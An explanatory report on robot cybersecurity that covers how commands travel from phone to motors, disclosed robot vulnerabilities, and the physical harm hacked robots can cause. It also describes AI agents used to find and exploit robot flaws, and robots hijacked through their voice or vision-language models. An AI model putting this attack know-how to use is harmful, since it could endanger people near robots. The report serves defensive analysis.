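# Hacking and Malware in Autonomous Robots, and the Case for Simpler Machines

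## What is there to hack in a robot, and what does "simpler" mean?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do next and moves, without a person directing each motion. Examples include warehouse carts, robot vacuum cleaners, four-legged inspection robots, humanoids and self-driving cars. Many are also networked computers that take commands from phones, download new software and send sensor readings to their makers. Someone who breaks into a robot can steal or destroy data, as they could on an office computer, but can also make the robot move or fall over.

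How much that matters depends on the robot's body. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 metres per second carries about 225 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a 15 kg weight has after falling 1.5 metres. The TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research, weighs under 4 kg and reaches 0.46 metres per second, according to TurtleBot's specifications. The same formula, half the mass times the square of the speed, gives it about 0.4 joules. An intruder who exploited the same software flaw in both machines would control more than five hundred times as much kinetic energy in the four-legged robot as in the TurtleBot.

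One proposed remedy is to build simpler robots. Whether it works depends on where an outsider can gain access to the robot and on what "simpler" means, since the word can refer to several quite different changes.

### From the phone to the motors

Two studies of robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree show where a command goes when a robot's owner taps "walk forward" in a phone app. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a G1 humanoid and mapped its software, dividing the system into cloud services, the phone app and the robot itself. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) did similar work on the Go2, a four-legged robot sold to universities and hobbyists. Other makers arrange their systems differently but use most of the same parts.

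The app turns the tap into a message. Before the app can send it, a cloud server (an internet-connected computer that the manufacturer runs or rents) helps the phone and robot find each other. On the G1, the server sets up a live link using WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers. The manufacturer's servers also record which account owns each robot. In some designs, Sabouri notes, all commands and video pass through the manufacturer's servers. Those servers are then part of the robot's control path, even if they are on another continent.

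The message reaches the robot by radio. The Go2 has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a 4G mobile connection. It uses Bluetooth during the initial set-up, when the phone sends it the details of the home or office Wi-Fi network. When the message arrives, the robot should authenticate it. Authentication confirms the identity of a user or the source of a message. Encryption scrambles a message so that outsiders cannot read it, and a robot can have either protection without the other.

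The main computer comes next. On the G1, it has an eight-core processor and runs Linux, the operating system of most internet servers. It starts 22 separate programs when the robot is turned on, one of which receives messages from the phone and passes them on inside the robot. On the Go2, an internal network switch also connects a faster computer for mapping and AI work, so the robot contains its own small computer network. The doctoral thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) calls robots "networks of networks" for this reason.

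Much of the traffic on such internal networks uses ROS, the Robot Operating System, a set of free software libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A developer splits the robot's software into programs called nodes, each of which "should do one logical thing", according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Nodes* page. One node might handle the camera and another plan a route. Nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. When a node publishes a message to a topic, every node that subscribes to the topic receives it. ROS 2, the current generation, delivers messages using DDS (the Data Distribution Service), an industry standard for passing data between programs that military and financial systems also use.

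*Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement as anonymous, since a publisher needs no list of its readers and a developer can watch any topic by subscribing to it. The ROS 2 documentation's *About Discovery* page explains that nodes also connect automatically. When a node starts, it advertises its presence to the others on the same network and in the same ROS domain, and they reply with the details needed to connect. This makes it easy to add a sensor or replace a planner, but it makes things just as easy for an intruder who has reached the internal network, unless something checks who is publishing. The first generation of ROS had no built-in security. ROS 2 offers authentication, encryption and rules on who may send what, but the documentation's *ROS 2 Security* page states that these features are off by default. Even after a developer turns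 them on, a misconfigured node will by default still start, but without the protection.

"Walk forward" now reaches the motion controller, the program that turns a general instruction into targets for individual joints. From here on the work is a loop. The ros2_control documentation's *Getting Started* guide, for a ROS 2 framework that does this job, sets out the cycle: read the hardware, compare the target value with the measured one, compute a correction from the difference, write the correction to the hardware, and begin again. In its simplest form the correction is

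u = K(r − y)

where r is the target (say, a knee angle), y the measured angle, and K a fixed number, the gain, that sets how hard the motor reacts to a given error.

The formula shows three ways an intruder can misdirect a joint. The intruder can falsify the target r, alter K so that the joint reacts too weakly or overshoots and shakes, or falsify the measurement y. For example, if the knee is at its target of 30 degrees but the reading is 20, the controller calculates an error of 10 degrees and drives the knee past the target, even though its code is working as written.

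Finally, the numbers reach a set of microcontrollers, small single-purpose computers close to the motors. NU MSR's *ROS Control*, a university teaching page, describes how they convert the numbers into the voltages that turn each motor, and convert sensor voltages back into numbers. The built-in software that runs a device's hardware, as on these chips, is called firmware.

### From the sensors back to the phone

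Sensors send data back to the robot's software. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial sensor measures tilt and acceleration. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) cover the surroundings, and microphones pick up speech. A program called a state estimator combines some of these readings into an estimate of how the robot is standing and moving, which the motion controller uses in its next cycle.

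This loop has to be fast. Legged robots balance actively, and Sabouri puts the rate of their balancing loops at 100 to 1,000 cycles per second, which leaves 1 to 10 milliseconds per cycle. A person steering by handheld controller can tolerate a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds. Balance therefore has to be controlled on board, while the slower work goes to the cloud. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of humanoid security, describes the same division. Sensing, processing and movement form a local loop, while learning, software updates and telemetry (the regular reports that a machine sends to its maker) go through remote servers. The survey also points out that intrusions must be detected faster on a walking robot than on an office network. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable in an office, but on a walking robot it would be too long to prevent a fall, and the detector could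 only help explain the fall afterward.

The robot then sends out a copy of the sensor data over the same connections that bring commands in. The phone receives video and battery status, and the manufacturer receives telemetry.

### What breaking in means

Hacking here means getting a computer to act, or to give up data, without its owner's permission. An intruder usually gets in through a vulnerability, which is a mistake in software or hardware. The most powerful access to the main computer is root access, which is full control of the operating system. With it, an intruder can read what the sensors send to that computer and replace the motion controller with another program. Whether the intruder can also rewrite the firmware on the motor controllers depends on how the designers separated them from the main computer, and much of the argument about simpler robots rests on that separation.

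Malware is software installed to make a machine serve someone other than its owner. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help, so it can infect a whole fleet of robots overnight, whereas a human intruder has to break into each robot separately.

The attack surface is every point where an outsider can send data to a system or get it to act. On the route just described, it includes the phone app, the owner's account on the server, every radio, the update service and the sockets that engineers use for testing. It also includes the sensors, because an outsider can send them data as light or sound, for example by aiming a laser at a lidar. Location adds to the exposure, since anyone who walks past a robot in a hospital corridor can touch it, while a company's servers are kept behind a locked door.

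### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" for protection from accidents and malfunctions, and "security" for protection from adversaries, people who want the machine to misbehave. Mayoral-Vilches's thesis instead defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the robot, and security as protecting the robot from its surroundings. Those definitions are useful in some cases, but they count a hacked robot that injures a bystander as a failure of both kinds, which does little to separate the causes. This report therefore uses the distinction between accidents and adversaries.

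iRobot Education's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* page explains that the Create 3, the motorised base under the TurtleBot 4, normally limits itself to 0.306 metres per second because at higher speeds it might not stop in time after its sensors detect a drop such as a staircase. With the safety features off, it can reach 0.460 metres per second, about 50% faster. Stopping distance under steady braking grows with the square of speed, so the robot then needs about 2.3 times the distance to stop. The base also normally limits how far it reverses, because its drop sensors are all at the front.

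These are sensible protections against accidents, but they are software settings, which iRobot lets users change so that the more adventurous can have full control. An intruder with the same access could change them too. This is not a defect in a 4 kg classroom robot, but on a heavier machine, a speed limit that any program with access can remove would give no protection against an adversary, even if it worked well in accident tests.

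### Why an attack differs from a fault

Safety engineers deal with random faults by estimating how often parts fail and adding spares. Suppose two speed sensors each fail in one hour out of every thousand. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If they aren't independent, the second number must be replaced by the chance that one sensor fails given that the other has failed. When both sensors take their firmware from one update server, an intruder who controls the server can corrupt them together. That chance is then close to 1, and the spare sensor adds almost no protection against such an attack.

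An attacker can also choose when to cause a fault. Sabouri gives the example of a 50-millisecond communication delay, which would hardly affect a wheeled robot but can make a four-legged robot miss a step on a staircase and fall. A random delay will mostly occur when the robot is standing still or on level ground, but an attacker can wait until it is on the stairs.

An attacker can also choose the input. Vehicles often combine several sensors to work out their position, so that one bad reading does little damage. Surve and colleagues describe an attack on Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in which researchers fed in false satellite-positioning signals. The estimated position moved sideways by more than 10 metres within minutes, while the system kept reporting normal operation. The researchers designed the size and timing of the errors to pass the system's checks,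 and a broken receiver would be unlikely to produce such errors by chance.

The same attack can also defeat human supervision. Surve and colleagues also cite work on an industrial arm in which researchers altered the robot's program while its status display continued to show normal operation. The operator, who was supposed to be the backup, therefore saw false information.

Some protections against accidents also work against attackers. A motor too weak to injure anyone is still too weak when an attacker controls the robot. For any safeguard, it is useful to ask whether it would still work if someone were trying to defeat it.

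### Three meanings of "simpler"

A robot's configuration is the set of functions, software, hardware and connections it operates with, and one model may run in several configurations. People who recommend simpler robots may mean any of three changes to the configuration.

"Simpler" may mean having fewer functions. In Mayoral-Vilches's snapshot of the G1's memory use, the voice-interaction program occupied 1.15 gigabytes, more than eight times the 136 megabytes occupied by the main motion controller. Memory use is a poor measure of danger, but these figures suggest that much of a modern robot's software has nothing to do with walking. A G1 without speech would have less software for an intruder to exploit, but its owner would have to give orders some other way.

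"Simpler" may mean having fewer connections. A robot can have elaborate navigation and vision on board with no link to the internet, while a basic wheeled machine with a camera may be online day and night. Cutting functions and cutting connections are therefore separate decisions. A disconnected robot also can't receive the remote updates that manufacturers use to repair vulnerabilities.

"Simpler" may also mean that a robot stays complex as a whole but has one component that can overrule the rest on something that matters, such as how fast the motors may turn, and is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The aim is to shrink what security specialists call the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-checked controller takes over when a complex one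 nears an unsafe state. Such designs depend on isolation, an enforced barrier that stops one software component from altering another. The TurtleBot 4 lacks this isolation even though it has separate computers for mapping and AI and for the base, which controls its own wheels and speed, because the base accepts changes to its limits from outside.

It is not obvious which of two designs is simpler. Macenski and colleagues concede that for a single, well-defined problem, one special-purpose program can run more efficiently than a collection of nodes. They still favour many small components because engineers can test them separately and contain a fault in one of them. The single program has fewer internal messages for an attacker to forge, but a person can check the collection one part at a time. Counting components would therefore not show which design is simpler. The three meanings of "simpler"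 call for different evidence, so each is tested separately later in this report.

"Safety case" is ambiguous too. In ordinary English, the safety case for simpler robots is the argument that they would hurt fewer people. In engineering, a safety case is a formal document that presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. From here on, the term means the document.

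## How do attackers get into robots?

Security researchers have found ways to break in at nearly every stage between the phone and the motors. Most of the public evidence comes from people who bought a robot, studied its software and published the results, and many of them chose Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that Unitree's robots are affordable, easy to buy and already in use around the world. Unitree is therefore the best-documented manufacturer, but published flaws don't show whether its robots are less secure than more expensive ones that few outsiders have examined.

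### Wireless set-up

When an owner's phone sends a new robot the Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth, the robot has to accept messages from a phone it has never connected to. It therefore needs a way to tell the owner's phone from a stranger's.

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in this step, which they named UniPwn. The robots encrypted their set-up messages with keys built into the firmware, and Makris had posted those keys online in July. Anyone who had the keys could also pass the authentication check. They could then use a command injection flaw, in which a program treats text from a user as an instruction to the operating system. An attacker could put commands in the name and password of a Wi-Fi network, and the robot would run them with root access.

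A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security agency, covers two four-legged robots and two humanoids, because Unitree based the firmware of all its models on the same code. Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after the two went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

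Eleven months later, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, the result of about three months' work on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the G1. He described two chains of weaknesses, one of which starts over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth chain attacks a sounder design than UniPwn did. The robot sends its key to any nearby device that requests it, but inside an encrypted package that only Unitree's cloud service can open (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). This might have been adequate if the service had opened packages only for the robot's owner, but it opened them for anyone with a free Unitree account.

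The key let Laflamme authenticate to the robot and connect it to his own Wi-Fi network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists two weaknesses in the robot's own software. The Wi-Fi set-up code inserted outside text into a script without making it safe, the same kind of mistake as in UniPwn. The Bluetooth program also had a buffer overflow, meaning it could write more data than its allotted memory could hold and overwrite whatever lay next to it. The overflow gave Laflamme root access to the computer that controls the G1's motors, camera and speaker. He reproduced his findings on four robots, according to Xakep's Russian-language report, *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

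| | UniPwn | UniBLEed, Bluetooth chain |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Robots affected | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 |
| Weakness in authentication | Keys built into the firmware and already public | Cloud service released a robot's key to any account holder |
| Weakness that let outside code run | Command injection | Buffer overflow |
| Access gained | Root | Root |
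| Repair | Unitree announced most fixes on 29 September 2025 | Cloud check in July 2026, firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026 |

Unitree added the missing ownership check on its own servers, which protected every robot at once. The other weaknesses remain in any robot with the old firmware. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that the cloud-assisted route still works for anyone who already has a robot's key or the account it belongs to. As of 28 August, the site could find no firmware version confirmed to close the gap. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Laflamme has since named 1.5.5.0 as the version that blocks the attack chain, although he has not checked it himself. Unitree had also become easier to deal with. It paid Laflamme a reward, and he called the collaboration close to ideal.

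According to both disclosures, an infected robot could attack the next one over Bluetooth, as a worm would. Makris and Finisterre's published example only reboots a robot. Laflamme tested the spread in 2026, but on only two robots in the same room, so the test doesn't show how far a worm would travel through a warehouse full of robots. The cloud repair has since broken that exact method.

### Internal messages that accept any sender

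Laflamme's other chain starts on the local network, without Bluetooth, and uses the robot's internal messaging. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* lists three weaknesses: a bridge that passes messages from the network to the internal system without authentication, a key that any program on the robot can read, and a path traversal, which lets someone save a file outside its intended folder. The path traversal was in the upload function of the G1's AI chatbot, and a file saved in the wrong folder could then run with root access.

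This supports the case for fewer functions, since an outsider gained control of the motors through a chatbot that the robot doesn't need for walking. But removing the chatbot would have left the unauthenticated bridge in place, and an attacker could have looked for a flaw in another program behind it.

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, has a similar problem. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an INCIBE advisory on version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Anyone who had joined the robot's own Wi-Fi network could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras, steer it and send commands, including the emergency stop. Two further flaws could let an outsider join a live session unnoticed, or cut the operator off and keep them from taking back control. INCIBE knew of no fix. The usual argument for keeping a person in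 charge of such a robot largely assumes that the person's connection will hold, but here an attacker on the same network can cut it.

Factory arms can have this weakness too. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* describes a command injection flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots' collaborative arms, which work alongside people. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw, which let an attacker run commands with full privileges and no password through one of the arm's network services. The attack works only if the owner has switched that service on and the network lets the attacker reach it. Universal Robots says it does not design its products for direct access from the internet, so an attack is more likely to start from an infected computer in the same factory. The flaw, CVE-2026-8153, has a severity of 9.8 out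 of 10, and version 5.25.1 fixes it.

The severity score rates how easily an attacker can use a flaw and what the flaw does to the computer and its data. An office printer and a robot arm with the same flaw could get the same score, so a 9.8 doesn't measure the danger to people nearby.

### Cloud accounts

Besides authenticating a user, a server has to check whether they are allowed to have what they request, which is called authorisation. The cloud flaw in UniBLEed was an authorisation failure. The account was genuine, but the server never checked whose robot the key belonged to.

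A researcher who goes by tokay0 found the same kind of mistake in Shark's robot vacuums. Each vacuum had a digital certificate to identify itself to the cloud, but an attacker could use the certificate from one vacuum to send commands to others. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026. Encrypting the connection would not have helped in either case, because the server accepted requests that the attacker sent through the proper channel.

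### Software updates

An update replaces the robot's software, so an attacker who can forge and deliver one may not need any other flaw. The usual protection is a digital signature, which lets the robot check that the update came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it. Encryption is a poor substitute if attackers can get the key.

According to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could recover the key material for Unitree's updates, alter an update and have the robot accept it as genuine. The problem appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. The year before, Mayoral-Vilches had found a related weakness in Unitree's G1, which encrypted its configuration files with keys that never change.

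Some consumer products have even less protection. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, accepted update data with no signature. The Hypershell X, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk, relied on a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum can detect accidental damage to the file but not deliberate tampering, because an attacker can calculate a new number for the altered file.

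### Maintenance access and suppliers

Manufacturers also deliberately leave ways in so that their engineers can repair robots remotely. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that all Yarbo robot mowers, which weigh over 200 pounds (about 90 kg), share one root password. Makris, who also worked on UniPwn, discovered this and told Yarbo, which replied that it had designed the access to help solve customers' problems. Owners can change the password, but every update restores the original. Yarbo later fixed some flaws in its app, but the more serious ones in the mower's firmware remained when SlashGear wrote.

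Remote repair doesn't require a shared password. If each mower had its own, someone who extracted the password from their mower could access only that mower. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that another robot mower, the Hookii Neomow, had a debugging service that gave root access without a password to anyone on the same network.

A robot also inherits its suppliers' mistakes. Mayoral-Vilches describes the G1 as a combination of Chinese hardware, open-source messaging software and Unitree's own control programs, so its owner has to trust several organisations. Attackers can also tamper with the design of a part before the robot is built. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered the design file for a 3D-printed drone propeller. The propeller passed a visual inspection and then broke in flight.

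The manufacturer's servers are also part of this supply chain. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 kept connections open to outside servers and sent them sound, images and data about its surroundings and motors, without asking or notifying the owner. Anyone who broke into those servers could collect the data without touching the robot. He also ran an AI agent on the G1 to map the manufacturer's cloud servers and prepare an attack on them, so a hacked robot can be used to attack other computers too.

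Robots that take orders through an AI model can also be attacked through that model. Surve and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden sounds triggered commands in speech systems, and one in which a tampered vision-language model made a robot arm do what an attacker wanted.

### AI agents that look for flaws

Laflamme needed months for the G1. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could speed up such work on simpler products. They gave an agent called CAI the product names of the Hookii mower, the Hypershell frame and the HOBOT window cleaner, but no technical documents. The agent looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and developed working attacks where it could. Human operators guided it and intervened when a test began to reach the manufacturers' servers.

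The team reports 38 vulnerabilities: 9 in the mower, 12 in the Hypershell and 17 in the window cleaner. It rated 30 of them high or critical. The agent was active for about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The team does not present these rough figures as controlled measurements. Two of the Hypershell findings came from reading code and have no working attack, and one finding on the window cleaner appeared only once.

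The paper's larger claims go beyond its data. Its abstract says that the 38 flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 33 hours. A separate human team examined the Hypershell in about five hours and got similar results. The paper also concludes that anyone with access to such tools can now hack a robot, but it did not test this, because security professionals guided the agent. A fair test would have given the agent to people with no background in robotics and counted the flaws they found.

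Most of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes both CAI and the Robot Immune System, the defence that the paper proposes to extend with AI. The company therefore gains if readers conclude that AI has made robots easier to attack and that they need AI to defend them. Still, the basic result is believable, because an agent doesn't have to be very capable to find many of the flaws, such as services with no password, a default password that nobody had changed, and updates with no signature. There is also evidence from outside robotics. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in software without hints, though Anthropic too was testing its own product.

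Faster discovery helps owners only if manufacturers act on it. The team tried to report its findings to all three companies, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

### What counts of flaws leave out

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. *Modern Robotics & A.I.* reports the first results. Of 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that attackers can use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 require someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably require an attacker who can already run software on the machine, since that is the only other category in the standard scoring system.

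The database has 255 records specifically about robots. In 167 of these (65.5%), the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by the user. The group confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but stressed that this was its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks.

The figure for flaws with "no confirmed fix" includes those that a manufacturer repaired without announcing it, as well as those it ignored. UniBLEed would have belonged in that category in late August 2026, even though Unitree had already changed its cloud service. The group's organisers also have a commercial interest in robot security. They are the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7, according to CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, and VicOne sells security services to robot makers, as The Robot Report describes.

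Any such count depends on where people have looked. A small group of researchers produced much of the evidence in this section. Makris worked on both UniPwn and the Yarbo mower, and Laflamme, who found UniBLEed, also co-authored the study that used AI agents. If they had studied other brands, those brands would have more records, so a manufacturer with no records may have secure robots or robots that nobody has examined. Some known flaws also never enter the catalogues. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request CVE numbers for their 38 because they think the system does little to get products repaired.

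The number of records doesn't measure how many robots are at risk either. UniPwn's command injection has one record that covers four models, while a rare laboratory robot could have a dozen records. Estimating risk requires knowing how many robots run the faulty version, how many of those an attacker can reach, and how many attackers are trying.

The aggregator page *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities* lists 33 flaws published since 2020 in ROS, the software that many robots use for internal messages. Someone has published a working way to exploit 22 of them, but none is in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been used in real attacks. This is weak evidence that criminals have not yet attacked ROS, because an owner whose robot crashes into a shelf may well call the repair service without suspecting an intruder, and then no agency would hear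 of it.

### Scoring robots from their documents

Surve and colleagues tried to compare robots more systematically. They searched four academic databases, found 530 papers and kept 89, from which they drew a list of 39 attacks and 35 defences. For each attack they multiplied an estimate of its likelihood by an estimate of its impact to get a severity. For each robot they then estimated how much every defence would reduce every attack, given how fully the manufacturer had put it into practice. If e₁, e₂ and so on are those reductions, the combined protection against one attack is

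c = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e₃₅)

Each robot's score is the average of c over all attacks that apply to it, weighted by severity. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit scored 79.5%, the G1 EDU scored 48.9%, and SoftBank's social robot Pepper scored 39.9%.

The team estimated these numbers from data sheets, official documentation and an assumed standard use, without attacking a robot. Varying the estimates at random by up to 25% in 1,000 simulations moved the scores by only about 3 to 4 percentage points, so small errors in the estimates matter little. But the simulations can't reveal a software mistake that no data sheet mentions. The survey rated the G1 EDU's application layer, which includes task programs and their interfaces, as a relative strength, but a year later Laflamme got root access through the robot's chatbot. The survey also listed unauthorised access to the robot's interfaces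 among the G1's weaknesses, and the unauthenticated bridge fits that description.

The formula also assumes that defences fail independently, like the two speed sensors in the earlier example. Two defences that each stop half of all attempts would together stop 75% of them (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). If one stolen key defeats both, the second adds no protection. In UniBLEed, according to Paganini, a single key opened both the Bluetooth commands and the signalling for the robot's remote link.

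The score also can't settle whether a simpler robot would be safer, because it measures how well a robot defends what it has. The authors warn that a less capable robot may score higher just because it lacks some vulnerable parts. Removing a function can also lower the score. Suppose a robot faces two equally severe attacks, with 90% protection against one and 50% against the other. Its score is 70%. If the owner removes the function that the better-defended attack depends on, the score falls to 50%, even though attackers have one fewer way in.

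### Attacks by people who meant harm

UniPwn, UniBLEed and the other cases so far were the work of researchers. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid when they published their survey in 2025. According to TechRadar, CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting the Universal Robots flaw when it became public, although the site wrote in its headline that malware was targeting industrial robots. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw.

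The research literature can blur the difference between demonstrations and real attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call Akerbeltz "the first documented case of industrial robot ransomware", meaning malware that locks a machine until its owner pays. Researchers built Akerbeltz as a demonstration on Universal Robots arms, and several of them also wrote the 2026 study.

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse at people through the speakers, Australia's ABC News reported that October. In August 2024, researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed at DEF CON that they could hijack Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones. Ecovacs attributed the May attacks to credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords stolen from other websites. If the company is right, the attackers used reused passwords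 rather than the Bluetooth flaw, and a database of robot flaws would not list that weakness.

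## What harm can a hacked robot do?

Hackers who took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in 2024 used them to shout abuse. A vacuum can't do much worse to a person, but someone who controls a larger robot's software can do physical harm by commanding the motors directly, changing the settings that shape each movement, falsifying sensor data, or delaying or blocking messages. These attacks call for different defences, since a check that would detect a punch could easily miss a two-millimetre error in a weld.

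### Direct command of the motors

Late in 2025, Shipei Qu of the security company Darknavy showed a reporter from the Chinese news service Yicai that he could take over a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. Then, on Qu's command, it rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xuangan Xiao explained that the attacker bypasses the official remote control and drives the motors directly (Qiao, 2025, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*). A limit that existed only in the remote control would therefore not have restrained the robot.

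In late 2025, researchers at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, hijacked a commercial humanoid robot through its voice interface. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that the robot then followed a hostile order, walking up to a mannequin on the stage and striking it.

At a hacker congress in Hamburg, the Darknavy researchers also showed a recording of a Unitree G1 punching a test dummy. According to heise online's *39C3*, Unitree sells a cheaper version of the G1, the Air, whose software blocks some complex movements. The researchers needed two weeks of intensive work to get past the protection, and Qu confirms in *Skynet Starter Kit* that they unlocked movements Unitree had deliberately disabled. The Air's joints and motors can still make these movements, so the restrictions last only as long as its software is intact.

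An intruder can also take control of a robot while a person is operating it. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of this on the Raven II, a research robot with two surgical arms that an operator controls from a console over a network. Twenty students used it to move rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. The researchers took control of the arms from another computer on the same network, and the Raven ignored the operator's commands.

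In another test the team altered the operator's commands on their way to the robot, for example by reversing the grippers or inverting both arms. Five students rated the difficulty, and all but one seem to have noticed that something was wrong. They adjusted within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even to a complete inversion, and everyone finished the task. However, the students knew that an attack might come, and a surgeon with a blade in a patient could do a lot of damage in 1.5 seconds. Combinations of these changes also made people drop blocks or move the arms out of the permitted area.

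### Small changes to settings

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can leave the robot's commands alone and change how it carries them out. In the best-known experiment, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues broke into the controller of an ABB factory arm, as described in their 2017 paper *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. The six-jointed arm can carry 6 kg and cost about $75,000, including its cage, controller and installation.

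The team halved the gain of the first joint and commanded the arm to move in a straight line. The arm's path bent by less than 2 millimetres. In the simple control formula u = K(r − y), halving K doubles the error needed to produce the same push against friction and gravity, so the joint falls further behind its target. A lower gain also weakens the response in ABB's controller, which uses a more elaborate formula.

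An error of 2 millimetres can be enough to ruin a workpiece, according to Quarta and colleagues. Mark Nunnikhoven of Trend Micro, a security company that took part in the research, warns in Dark Reading's *Researchers Hack Industrial Robot* that such a defect in an aircraft could be catastrophic. The faulty part would first have to pass inspection, but an attacker who knew the inspectors' tolerances could choose an error small enough to pass. The defect could then hurt people who had never been near the robot.

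The same controller also stores speed limits, brake settings and calibration data. It uses the calibration data to convert sensor readings into real joint angles, so a wrong value misdirects a joint just as a false reading does. Quarta and colleagues prepared calibration files that they expected to drive the joints beyond their structural limits and make the arm collapse on itself. They loaded the files but did not start the robot. They showed the files to a technician who normally ran it, and he confirmed that the result would be destructive. The team measured the 2-millimetre error, but the collapse is the technician's prediction, supported by the team's study of the control code. ABB has since fixed most of the flaws the team used.

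### False sensor data

A false tilt reading can do more harm than a false joint angle, which drives a single knee past its target. The false tilt reading can make a walking robot fall, because the controller shifts the robot to correct a lean that doesn't exist.

Attackers can mislead people in the same way. Factory workers program and steer an arm with a teach pendant, a handheld unit with a screen and a joystick. Quarta and colleagues changed the pendant's software so that the screen showed the motors off and the arm under manual control. The motors were actually on, and the arm was in automatic mode, ready to run a stored program. A technician who trusted the screen could have walked up to the arm just as an attacker started it. Even a normal movement is dangerous to someone standing in the arm's path.

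The arm in the experiment worked inside a cage, which gives people some protection. ABB's YuMi is built to work beside people without a cage, and its switch between manual and automatic mode is in software. The team had no YuMi to test, but found signs in its code that an intruder could change the mode without the operator's involvement.

A surgeon who operates through a video link depends even more on what the robot sends back. Bonaci and colleagues point out that false video or touch feedback could lead the surgeon to injure a patient with movements that would have been right if the feedback had been accurate. They expect this attack to be harder to carry out than altering commands, because the robot sends back so much data, but also harder to detect. It would also make blame harder to assign, because a court might ask whether the surgeon should have noticed that the feedback was false.

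### Late and missing messages

Authentication can stop forged commands, but an attacker may still be able to delay genuine ones, and delay alone can make a machine unstable.

Take a cart that is supposed to follow a line on the floor. Let x be its distance from the line, and suppose that the controller moves it back at a speed proportional to that distance. If every correction is based on a measurement that is d seconds old, then

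x′(t) = −K x(t − d)

where x′ is the rate at which the error changes and K is the gain, measured per second. With K = 10 and no delay, a cart 1 centimetre to the left of the line starts moving right at 10 centimetres per second and slows down as it approaches. The error shrinks smoothly towards zero.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the cart reaches the line after 0.1 seconds, but the controller is still using measurements from when it was 1 centimetre to the left, so it keeps pushing right at full speed. By the time the measurements show the cart on the line, it is 1.5 centimetres to the right. The controller then makes the same mistake in the other direction, and the cart swings about 2.1 centimetres to the left. Each swing is larger than the last because the controller responds to where the cart used to be, so for part of every swing it pushes the cart away from the line.

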